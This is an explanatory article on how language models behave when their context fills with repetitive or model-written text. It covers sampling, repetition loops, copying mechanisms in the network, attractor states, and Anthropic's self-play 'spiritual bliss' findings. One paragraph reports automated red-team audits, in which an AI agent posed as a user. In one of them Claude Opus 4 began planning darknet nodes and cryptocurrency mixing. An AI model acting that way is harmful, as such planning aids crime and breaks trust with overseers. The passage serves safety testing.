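# What language models do when their context fills with degenerate machine output

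## What it means for a model's context to fill with machine output

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes each word based on the text before it, and in some settings nearly all of that text is its own earlier output. Anthropic, which develops Claude, created such a setting by connecting two copies of the same model and telling them they could act freely, with no task and no person taking part. Some pairs began by inventing a small project or a question to pursue, but drifted away from it within a few turns. After thirty turns, more than half of the conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6 had shrunk to an exchange of single emoji.

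A model's context is all the text it receives when it predicts the next word, including its own output. A context is degenerate when it consists mostly of repetitive, incoherent or nearly empty text, usually written by models.

### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a context $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model computes a probability $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, the sampler, picks one token and appends it to the context, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer context. Generated tokens enter this calculation just as tokens typed by a person do, so an odd phrase early in a reply affects the probabilities of everything after it.

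Samplers differ in how much randomness they use to choose the next token. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.65, "sofa" 0.28 and "roof" 0.07. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, "mat". Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, rescales the results so that they sum to one, and then draws at random. A temperature $\tau$ of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 raises "mat" to 0.84 and lowers "roof" to 0.01. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a threshold and draws only among those, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes "roof". Chen and Wang (2026) report in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that developers of several open models recommend a temperature of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95. They also point out that once a single token reaches the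 threshold on its own, the sampler always picks it, even if the model gave other tokens some probability.

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. The first produces a base model, trained only to predict text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the first stage of this phase alone. A base model has no default character. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because lists of such questions are common on the web.

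Post-training gives the base model its assistant persona, the helpful character that the model then plays by default. Ettinger and colleagues did this in three steps: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards outputs that pass some check.

A chat template is a fixed format that turns a whole conversation into one string of text, with markers for whose turn it is, so that the likely continuation is an assistant's reply. It also determines what stays in the context. The template of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model from NVIDIA, drops the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives, but keeps it while the model takes a series of steps without the user. When two copies of a model converse, each copy's output ordinarily goes where a user's message would in the other's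 context.

### Five kinds of degenerate context

The simplest kind is the verbatim loop, in which the output repeats one token, sentence or paragraph. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) illustrates it with a passage that keeps returning to "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) explain in *DharmaOCR* that the model never emits the token that would end its reply, so the loop runs until it hits a preset length limit. Chen and Wang found loops in 21% of the tables, lists and similar structured outputs they requested from the small model Qwen3-4B at default settings, and in none of its prose. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a softer variant, in which a numbered list of constellations was mostly correct up to entry 47, after which every entry to number 88 was Volans.

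Repetitive text is common on the web but rare in training data because developers filter it out. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied a standard repetition filter to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 45.3% of the text remained. The Korean model project *KORMo* (2025) discards repetitive documents on the grounds that they can teach a model to repeat. *Nemotron 3 Nano* applies a similar filter to reasoning examples in post-training. This practice may not last, because Mohri and colleagues found in their experiments that large enough models, trained for long enough, did best on the unfiltered text.

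Incoherent text need not repeat. It may be ordinary prose with the words in random order, or strings of random letters. Mohri and colleagues made both kinds to test how much junk a model can tolerate in training. One common filter requires at least two occurrences of everyday English words such as "the" and "with", which strings of random letters seldom contain. Shuffled prose passes that filter, but few people have any reason to write it.

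The emoji exchange belongs to a third kind, the long dialogue between models. Researchers call it self-play when both sides are instances of one model and mixed-play when the models differ. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) started such dialogues from 50 seed sentences, and in 35 of them the models began echoing each other's last message before the 25th turn. The claim of rarity needs a qualification here, because developers do train on conversations in which a model wrote both sides. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, for example, describes lengthening real chats by having a model play the user, but that model is imitating a person who wants something. Judging by how developers build the data, dialogue in which neither side has a goal is probably much scarcer.

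A model can also fill its context with its own mistakes. This happens to agents, which are models that act through tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The surrounding program logs each action and its result in the context, including failures. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave six small models a choice of four actions and found that the probability of one faulty action rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the log showed it failing. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, although models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Fine-tuning data contains few logs of this sort, at least where developers screen it as in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, using a second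 model to read the simulated tool-use sessions and discarding those with actions that do not fit the goal.

In the last kind, a person takes part but contributes almost nothing. Anthropic repeatedly sent "hi" to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model commented on the pattern for about seven turns, and then its replies grew into serial stories with recurring animal characters. The stories escalated over 50 to 100 turns, and the replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji or a bare "hi". The model wrote nearly everything in that context. Real users presumably do this rarely and stop early, so a model has little to learn from.

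Training shapes a model's behaviour most directly in the situations its training data covers, and degenerate contexts are rare in that data. In such a context, the model has to extend what it learned elsewhere, and its developers may never have looked at how it behaves there.

### Attractor states

Conversations that start differently often end alike, and researchers describe this with the mathematical term "attractor". In a dynamical system, where a fixed rule determines how one state follows another, an attractor is a set of states that the system approaches from many starting points and then does not leave. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl, for example, comes to rest at the bottom. For language models, an attractor state is a pattern of behaviour that conversations reach from many starting points and then rarely leave. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn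 LLM Conversations*, add that the pattern should not depend on the topic. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial subjects and called the regions where each model's debates ended "attractor-like basins", stating explicitly that the term was an analogy.

The analogy is loose. Sampling adds randomness at every step, and the context keeps growing, so a conversation never returns to exactly the same state. The regions that Ko and Geiping found are broad, with a good deal of variation inside each. Twenty turns also cannot show that a conversation would stay in one region for two hundred.

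The mathematics of attractors fits simpler processes better. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model paraphrased a text, then repeatedly paraphrased its own output, until the results alternated between two versions. A verbatim loop under nucleus sampling can be an attractor in the strict sense. If the probability of every token in the loop stays above the sampling threshold, the sampler can only pick the next token of the loop, so the repetition continues.

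### Three measures of collapse

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and counting how many of them are repeats is the most direct way to detect a loop. Take this invented text, treating each word as a token and ignoring punctuation:

> The door is open. The door is open. The door is open. The door is open.

The text above has 16 words and therefore 14 runs of three words, of which only four are distinct, a share of 0.29. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes a score that adds up this share for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a text with no repetition scores 4. The text above scores 1.11. Another 16-word text, "The door is open. A cold wind moves the curtain while someone downstairs looks for keys," scores 3.94 because it repeats only the word "the".

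Compression programs save space by finding redundancy, so repetitive text has a higher compression ratio. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) defines this ratio as the length of the original text divided by the length of the compressed text. The text about the door has 71 characters. A crude shorthand, "4×The door is open.", needs 19, which gives a ratio of 3.7. The same shorthand does not shorten the text about the wind, whose ratio stays at 1. Real programs such as gzip also exploit much smaller regularities, so ordinary prose scores well above 1. Length also distorts the ratio. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, a set of full news articles had a ratio of 2.62, while their first three sentences alone had a ratio of 2.37, though the same journalists wrote both. Comparisons make sense only between texts of similar length.

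Neither measure detects text that repeats one idea in different words. For example, "The door is open. Nobody closed it. Anyone could walk in. The entrance stands unlocked now." also has 16 words and scores 3.94. Researchers use the term semantic collapse when meaning converges while the wording keeps changing, and detecting it requires other tools.

Entropy looks at the model's probabilities instead of the finished text. The formula, which *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies to whole answers, works equally well for the next token:

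$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is about 0.24 bits. Inside a loop it sinks towards zero, and *LoopGuard* (2026) describes loops as a "low-entropy repetitive regime" that is difficult to escape. Low entropy alone does not prove a loop, however, because the word after "The capital of France is" is also nearly certain. Measuring entropy also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model do not always provide.

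### Do such contexts reveal a model or distort it?

A conversation without a task or a person may reveal a model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways under specified conditions, because it removes what normally steers the model. Alternatively, these contexts may be so unlike the model's training text that the output reflects the strange input and is a poor guide to how the same model handles ordinary requests. Which reading is right depends largely on why the output collapses, and there are three main views on that.

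The first view is that models copy text already in the context because its presence makes it more probable, so repetition leads to more repetition whatever the model's character. The second, which Ko and Geiping trace to the writer Scott Alexander, is that repetition magnifies a model's own small leanings, because each reply slightly strengthens the tendencies in the message before it. The third, which Understanding AI sets out for long chats with people, is that the context moves the model out of its assistant persona, because each out-of-character reply makes the next one more likely.

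## The view that models collapse because they copy what they have just written

GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, had no assistant persona to lose, yet under some settings most of its outputs ended in a repetition loop. This is the simplest reason to suspect that collapse has little to do with character. On this view, a model trained to predict text learns that whatever has appeared before is likely to appear again, and that is enough to explain the loop.

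### Choosing the most probable word

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2 the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced such endings 73.66% of the time, compared with 0.28% for the human originals. Beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one, did so 28.94% of the time. In one example, it continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes and kept repeating the name of a Mexican university.

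The result was puzzling at the time because good models find good text probable. However, human writing is rarely the most probable text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model would be choosing among at each step, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, and greedy output had 1.50. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so a text made only of obvious choices is unlike what a person would write.

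"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" introduced nucleus sampling as a remedy. With a threshold of 0.95, only 0.36% of outputs looped, and perplexity was 13.13, close to that of human text. Sampling from all tokens reduced looping further, to 0.22%, but the text became incoherent because tens of thousands of improbable tokens together have a fair chance of being selected. Less random sampling brought the loops back, with a rate of 8.86% when only the top 40 tokens were available and the temperature was 0.7.

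The same model with the same probabilities therefore looped in three quarters of cases or almost never, depending on a sampling rule outside the model. This makes it hard to treat the looping as a trait of the model. However, nucleus sampling only makes a loop less likely to start, and the tendency to repeat remains in the model's probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues also found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it recurs, even when they assembled the phrase at random.

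### How one copy leads to the next

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this tendency to copy in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, then gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times in a row. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

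Let $p_{n,l}$ be the probability that the model gives to token $l$ of a sentence in its $n$-th repetition, with $n=0$ for the first occurrence, and let $L$ be the number of tokens in the sentence. The first measure is the average token probability:

$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_{n,l}$$

The second, $\mathrm{IP}_n$, is the share of tokens for which $p_{n,l} > p_{0,l}$, meaning that earlier copies have made them more probable. The third, the winner rate $\mathrm{WR}_n$, is the share of tokens that have become more probable and are also the model's top choice, so greedy decoding would pick them.

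An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose the four tokens of "I love oranges." have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.50 the first time, and 0.20, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45 the second time. The average rises from 0.17 to 0.45. Three of the four tokens become more probable, so $\mathrm{IP}_1$ is 0.75. If another word is still the most likely first word, only "love" and "oranges" are winners, and $\mathrm{WR}_1$ is 0.5.

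In the experiment, $\mathrm{IP}_1$ was above 90% for all three kinds of sentence, so a single earlier copy nearly always made repetition more likely. As copies accumulated, all three measures rose and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect.

The height of the ceiling matters a lot because a sentence repeats only if every token in it does. The probability that a ten-token sentence repeats in full is the per-token probability raised to the tenth power. The last column below assumes that this probability then stays fixed.

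| Probability of copying each token | Probability of repeating the whole sentence | Expected further copies in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 99 |

When sampling from the full distribution, a loop with a repeat probability of 0.9 per token usually breaks within a sentence, while one at 0.999 runs for about a thousand tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps a model out of loops early on, but it can also keep the model in a loop later. With a threshold of 0.95, the loop in the middle row would never break.

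Xu and colleagues also found that sentences that were initially more probable gained probability faster and reached a higher ceiling. Text that a model has just written under greedy decoding is probable by construction, so it is especially prone to looping.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, tested two model families with up to 65 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and found that the effect grew stronger with size. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a model from Meta, repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. The probability of repeated strings of random tokens also approached 1, which it had not done in the smaller model that Xu and colleagues studied. Random tokens have no theme or tone that could appeal to a persona, so this is a very clear case of copying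 that doesn't depend on one.

### Where the copying comes from

People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row; Xu and colleagues put the rate at 0.02% in their Wikipedia corpus. A model that imitates people should not do it either, so researchers have looked for why models repeat themselves in the language, the training data and the trained network.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame the structure of language. They simplify the model to a Markov chain, in which each word depends only on the word before it. Let $B$ be the table of these probabilities, so that $B_{ij}$ is the chance that word $j$ follows word $i$. The diagonal of $B^k$ then gives the chance of returning to a word after $k$ steps, and a repetition requires going round the same loop twice. This leads to their average repetition probability:

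$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\zeta n$ is the average number of different words that can follow a given word. In a two-word language where each word always leads to the other, as under greedy decoding, $\zeta n = 1$, every term equals 2 and the sum is infinite. If each word is instead followed by either word with probability 1/2, the terms are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and $R$ is 1. Despite its name, $R$ is an index and can exceed 1.

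Fu and colleagues use this to derive an upper bound on repetition that grows with a word's inflow, the sum of the probabilities with which all words lead to it. If "like", "love" and "want" each lead to "it" with probability 0.5, those three words alone give "it" an inflow of 1.5. Text keeps returning to such words, and each time it may start the same phrase again. The theory also implies that cutting off improbable tokens slightly increases repetition at a given temperature, which matches the GPT-2 figures, where nucleus sampling looped a little more than sampling from all tokens.

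The Markov assumption is the weak point because, as Xu and colleagues object, self-reinforcement depends on whole sentences much further back than the previous word. Fu and colleagues extend their result to real models, but they assume that departures from the Markov chain are small and average out to zero, whereas self-reinforcement always pushes in the same direction.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace the problem to ordinary repetition in the training data. They sorted the text in each of five datasets by how often word pairs recur, split each dataset into six parts, and trained a model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive greedy output, and this output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training data.

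This correlation could have other causes, so Li and colleagues also intervened in training. They randomly hid recurring word pairs from attention, the mechanism that lets each position in a text draw on information from earlier ones, so that the model could not rely on those pairs. The share of duplicate word pairs in its output fell from 47.05% to 9.78%, compared with 38.33% when they hid the same number of random tokens and 3.56% in human text. Preventing the model from learning to copy also made it worse at predicting human text, raising its perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26.

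Copying helps models predict text, which strongly supports the view that collapse is a by-product of learning something useful. Names and topic words recur within a document, and when Li and colleagues hid the earlier mentions of such words from a trained model, it predicted the later ones noticeably less well. Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. Models apparently learn this rule for words and extend it to whole sentences, where it does not hold.

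Li and colleagues argue that their explanation also covers the one based on inflow. Fu and colleagues had reduced loops by merging high-inflow word pairs into single vocabulary items. Li and colleagues found that merging only the pairs that recur within a sentence worked almost as well, while merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse. They also suggest that chat models loop less than base models because the examples used to fine-tune them are less repetitive. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition cut duplicate word pairs from 47.79% to 15.08%, while fine-tuning it on more repetitive instruction data built from Wikipedia raised the figure to 54.10%. If this generalises, the assistant persona contributes little to the difference between chat and base models. However, the two datasets differ in much besides repetition,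 so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### The parts of the network that copy

Attention consists of many separate units called heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a type, the induction head, that finds earlier instances of the current token and makes the token that came next more probable. Given the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which writes each token's identity into the position after it. The position of C therefore carries a record that B came before. At the second B, the induction head finds this record and copies C.

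These heads seem to be nearly universal. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight small models it examined, with scores between 0.869 and 0.978 on a test of this matching behaviour, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Disabling the strongest head significantly impaired copying in three of the models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, impaired copying as much or more, so copying does not depend on these heads alone.

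Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small models and searched the feed-forward blocks for neurons that were more active in the 30 tokens after a loop began than in the 30 before. A small number were clearly more active, and their activity kept rising as the loop went on. Switching them off stopped up to 25% of loops, or 35% with the best settings. Switching them on in normal text caused loops. In a passage about kitchen sinks, for example, the model finished its sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention.

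This is causal evidence, but it leaves about 70% of loops unexplained, and switching on random neurons also produced many loops. It is also unclear how the neurons relate to the induction heads. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which the neurons amplify the signal from the heads. Hiraoka and Inui found that the two aligned across layers in one model but did not align strongly in two others. The survey also summarises *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), which identified two parallel mechanisms behind repetition, only one of which is the circuit that copies patterns from the context.

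### A census of 17 models

If training data were the whole explanation, models trained on the same text should loop in similar ways. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, checked this on 17 existing models. He gave each model two random tokens, added its most probable next token, dropped the oldest of the three, and repeated. He did this from 96 starts per model and counted how many ended with one token repeating forever. In eight models at least 30% did, with one token dominating.

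The Pythia and GPT-Neo model families were trained on the same corpus. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, 43% of starts ended on a self-repeating token, compared with 5% in the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. Size did not explain the gap, because every Pythia model up to 1 billion parameters had this funnel structure and no GPT-Neo model up to 2.7 billion did. The larger GPT-Neo models also reached the line break, the token on which the Pythia models ended, but then continued to other tokens. A version of Pythia trained on a corpus without near-duplicates behaved like the original, but its training repeated part of that smaller corpus, which makes the comparison less clear. Inflow also explained the results poorly, since only one of 13 models ended on a token with higher inflow than equally common tokens.

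The census is observational and the work of one independent researcher, so it cannot overturn the training experiments of Li and colleagues. It also let the models see only two tokens at a time. When Vera Zúñiga let them see 16, self-repeating endpoints vanished in four of the six models he tried, and nine tokens of introductory text were enough to change a model's class. A model that sees two tokens has hardly anything to copy, so the census provides evidence about word-to-word habits but little about self-reinforcement. Still, how these models loop depended on something about each family besides corpus and size.

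### Circular reasoning

Models still get stuck in loops despite how much they have improved, as Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Circular Reasoning*. They studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and built a benchmark of 700 problems meant to provoke loops. Three of its seven tasks are long calculations, such as computing a square root digit by digit. The other four require keeping careful track of many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

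They distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a block of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, which is longer than any correct answer in the set. In a statement loop, the model repeats the same sentences. The table gives, for some of their models, the share of problems on which each one looped. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens, and the two commercial models ran at their default settings.

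| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | chat | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | commercial, reasoning on | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | commercial, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% |

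The commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The problems are also unusually likely to cause looping. On a set of competition mathematics problems, no model looped more than 10% of the time, and many never did.

Numerical loops fit the copying view almost perfectly. They are about as common in base and chat models as in reasoning models, so post-training seems to make little difference. A long division can correctly produce the same digits many times, and once these fill the recent context, the model keeps repeating them. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced these loops but did not eliminate them.

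Statement loops are harder to explain as copying. They are rare in base and chat models but can be very common in reasoning models, so something acquired in later training brings them on. Duan and colleagues describe a model that cannot solve the problem and does not stop, so it keeps starting over with words like "But" and "Wait". They grouped sentences by the model's internal state while writing them and found that the model was already cycling through the same groups while its wording still varied, before it began repeating itself verbatim. A detector trained on these internal states predicted 64% to 76% of loops, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead, but raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs.

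Once the words themselves repeat, the model copies what it has just written. Its attention concentrates on the very beginning of the context and on the most recent tokens, which by now are all copies. According to Duan and colleagues, a trained habit of second-guessing leads the model into a statement loop, and copying keeps it there. They did most of this analysis on two models, so the details may not carry over to others.

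### What the remedies leave in place

If loops come from copying, training a model not to copy should prevent them. Unlikelihood training does this most directly, by lowering the probability of tokens already in the context. In tests by Xu and colleagues, one version reduced the share of duplicate four-word runs in greedy output from 44.2% to 28.3%. A stricter version reduced it to 7.6%, but its continuations usually had little to do with the opening text. When the researchers gave models trained with unlikelihood sentences repeated many times, the probability of another copy still climbed. The training had made loops less likely to start but had not stopped them from reinforcing themselves once they did.

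Xu and colleagues therefore developed DITTO, a training method that fills the context with copies of one sentence and teaches the model to give each copy half the probability of the one before. After this training, the three measures fell as copies accumulated, and prediction of ordinary text improved slightly. Training on short loops of 150 tokens helped at first, but the probability of repeating rose again in longer contexts, as one would expect if models behave well mainly in the situations their training covers. How much DITTO helps in normal use is less certain. The share of duplicate four-word runs fell by half in the original tests, but only from 32.6% to 28.3% when Li and colleagues tested the method in their own set-up.

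Another common remedy, the repetition penalty, works at the sampling stage and lowers the score of every token that has already occurred. The open models on the circular-reasoning benchmark looped even with a repetition penalty applied throughout. For numbers, one reason is that all ten digits have occurred after a few dozen, so the penalty no longer favours one digit over another. A stronger penalty would also lower the scores of names and technical terms that a text needs to repeat.

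Preference training has done better in the narrow field of transcribing scanned documents. Cardoso and colleagues trained their transcription models with looping transcripts as the worse answer in each training pair. This cut loops by up to 87.6%, and their two final models looped on 0.4% and 0.2% of the benchmark. A looping request can nearly double the computing time and cost of serving a batch.

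Disabling the copying mechanisms entirely would be risky because useful and harmful copying share at least some components. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that models rely on the same pattern matching to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

### Can copying explain themes?

The copying view has few rivals as an explanation of verbatim loops. It accounts for loops in models without a persona and for loops of random tokens, and it predicts how the probabilities change from one copy to the next. Conversations between models are harder for it to explain. Suppose two different models each talk to a copy of themselves from the same open-ended prompt, and one pair ends up discussing consciousness while the other designs software systems. Neither theme was in the context at the start, so there was nothing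 to copy. If the models were only copying, the topic should depend on the prompt and chance, and both models should end up spread over the same range of topics.

Defenders of the view can reply that models copy more than words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head that copies meanings. They identified the two kinds by transplanting the activity of single heads from one prompt into another and checking which tokens each head made more probable. Heads of the first kind promoted the next token of a random string, while heads of the second kind promoted later parts of a word before the model had written the earlier ones, as if they carried the whole word at once. Disabling the second kind made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms but left literal copying intact.

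Disabling 32 heads of the first set had the opposite effect. Llama 2 was supposed to copy a sentence by Nabokov containing the words "reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". It instead wrote "reread my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence while keeping its meaning. A Llama 3 model treated the same way was supposed to copy a short program, but wrote a different program that does the same thing. Copying the meaning but not the wording could in principle keep a conversation on one theme while its wording changes, which is what semantic collapse looks like.

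Models can copy form in a similar way. Yan and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice examples with the questions and answer texts masked, leaving only the option letters and the word "Answer:", and the model still learned to reply with a letter. In another test, examples that all ended in "Answer: True" led a 65-billion-parameter model to judge a report of falling revenue as good news. A tone or a way of closing each message might perpetuate itself in the same way, and an exchange of farewells may be an example.

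These findings show that models can collapse this way, but not that they do so in conversations, because Feucht and colleagues studied single copying tasks in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Yan and colleagues used short prompts. Studying long dialogues would still leave a larger gap, because a model can copy a theme only after someone has raised it, and in a conversation without a person or a topic, only the model can do that. Xu and colleagues found that the sentences that reinforce themselves most are those to which the model already assigned high probability. If the same is true of themes, the ones that take over will be those a particular model slightly favored from the start, and copying alone does not explain why it favored them.

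## The view that repetition magnifies a model's own small leanings

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of its new model Claude Opus 4, free to talk about anything, nearly always turned to consciousness, and that most pairs ended up exchanging spiritual poetry, emoji or blank messages. Copying from the context doesn't easily explain this, because nobody had given them the subject. Anthropic also had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The best-known explanation is that the model had a slight leaning in this direction all along, and that talking to a copy of itself made the leaning grow.

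### What two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked about

The finding comes from the model's system card, a testing report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", to look for behaviour and preferences that might exist independently of human users.

In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty space to represent silence. The ideas resembled those of Buddhism and other Eastern traditions, but the copies almost never mentioned supernatural beings. One pair began with polite questions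 about how two AI models might differ and ended by exchanging folded-hands emoji and stage directions such as "[Perfect stillness]".

Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns, and nearly all of them shared a topic. "Consciousness" occurred in every conversation, on average 96 times. "Eternal" occurred in 99.5%, "dance" in 99% and "love" in 95%. The emoji at the end varied more from pair to pair. The most widespread one, a circling star, appeared in 65.5% of conversations, and the folded hands appeared in 42.5%. The spiral averaged 15 uses per conversation, but about nine-tenths of all its uses were in a single conversation, which contained 2,725.

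Anthropic also came across the spiritual state in its automated audits, in which an AI agent poses as a human user and probes the model for a specific kind of bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4 entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of these interactions, even though it had a task or role to perform, sometimes a harmful one. In one audit that tried to elicit dangerous reward-seeking, the model began by planning darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing and ended with lines about a "gateless gate" and a title of the Buddha. Kyle Fish, who ran the self-play experiments at Anthropic, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that the two sides often played out their adversarial roles before drifting into the state. Some of the 13% may have started out close to the state, because the 207 audit instructions included some that had both sides talk freely as AI systems and others that had the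 model communicate only in meaningless symbols.

In another set of runs, the copies could end the conversation at any point, and did so after about seven turns on average. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length, but typically stopped before the spiritual language, emoji or silence appeared. The last phase, unlike the first two, therefore seems to depend on a set-up that makes the copies keep writing after a natural ending.

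### How a slight lean could grow

Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, starts from a similar effect in images. The artist Gene Kogan had ChatGPT draw a well-known photograph as it would look five seconds later, then do the same with each result, hundreds of times. The people in it turned into grotesque caricatures of black people, and everything else disappeared. The same thing happened when the instruction was only to reproduce the image. Alexander supposes that the model had a slight bias towards adding diversity, either because developers had corrected an earlier tendency to draw only white people or because the model had picked it up from its training data. The bias would be too small to notice in a single image, but it accumulates because each round starts from the last result.

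Two copies of Claude in conversation form a similar loop, since each reply builds on the other's last message. Alexander proposes that Claude has a slight bias towards talking about consciousness and bliss, which comes from the assistant persona. In his account, a model trained to show certain traits will simulate the sort of person who has them, including that person's other traits. Anthropic presumably wanted Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the closest familiar type is "kind of a hippie". The bias is invisible in an answer about flatworm genetics, but when a conversation has no task to keep it grounded, the bias builds up and the persona becomes more pronounced.

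The leaning might also predate the persona. Felton (2025), in *The "Spiritual Bliss Attractor"*, quotes the philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah, who thinks it probably comes from Claude's training text or from the features the model extracted from that text. If he is right, a base model should already show some of it.

People at Anthropic found the amplification story plausible but incomplete. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team there, discussed it with Fish in *Claude Finds God*, an interview published in July 2025, and said it felt about right. In his account, models learn during fine-tuning to make conversations warmer, more curious and more open-hearted, and fifty rounds of that end in mantras and spiral emoji. Copies that started on some other topic would reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and then move into bliss. Fish told 80,000 Hours that agreeableness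 probably contributes. A human user usually has a different perspective and goals, whereas a copy is likely to share the model's interests and affirm them.

Neither claimed to know the cause. Bowman pointed out that successive Claude models differ in pre-training, data and fine-tuning all at once, so we can learn little about the cause of the behaviour by comparing them.

### Why a bias alone is not enough

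The argument needs both a bias and a loop that makes it grow. A simple equation separates the two. Let $x(t)$ be the strength of the lean in message $t$, on an arbitrary scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is obvious to any reader:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b$$

Here $b$ is the small bias the model adds each time it writes, and $a$ is the share of the previous message's lean that carries over into the reply. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with $b = 0.01$ and a starting lean of 0.

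| Feedback | After 7 turns | After 30 turns | After 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.9$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $a = 1$ | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| $a = 1.1$ | 0.09 | 1.64 | 11.64 |

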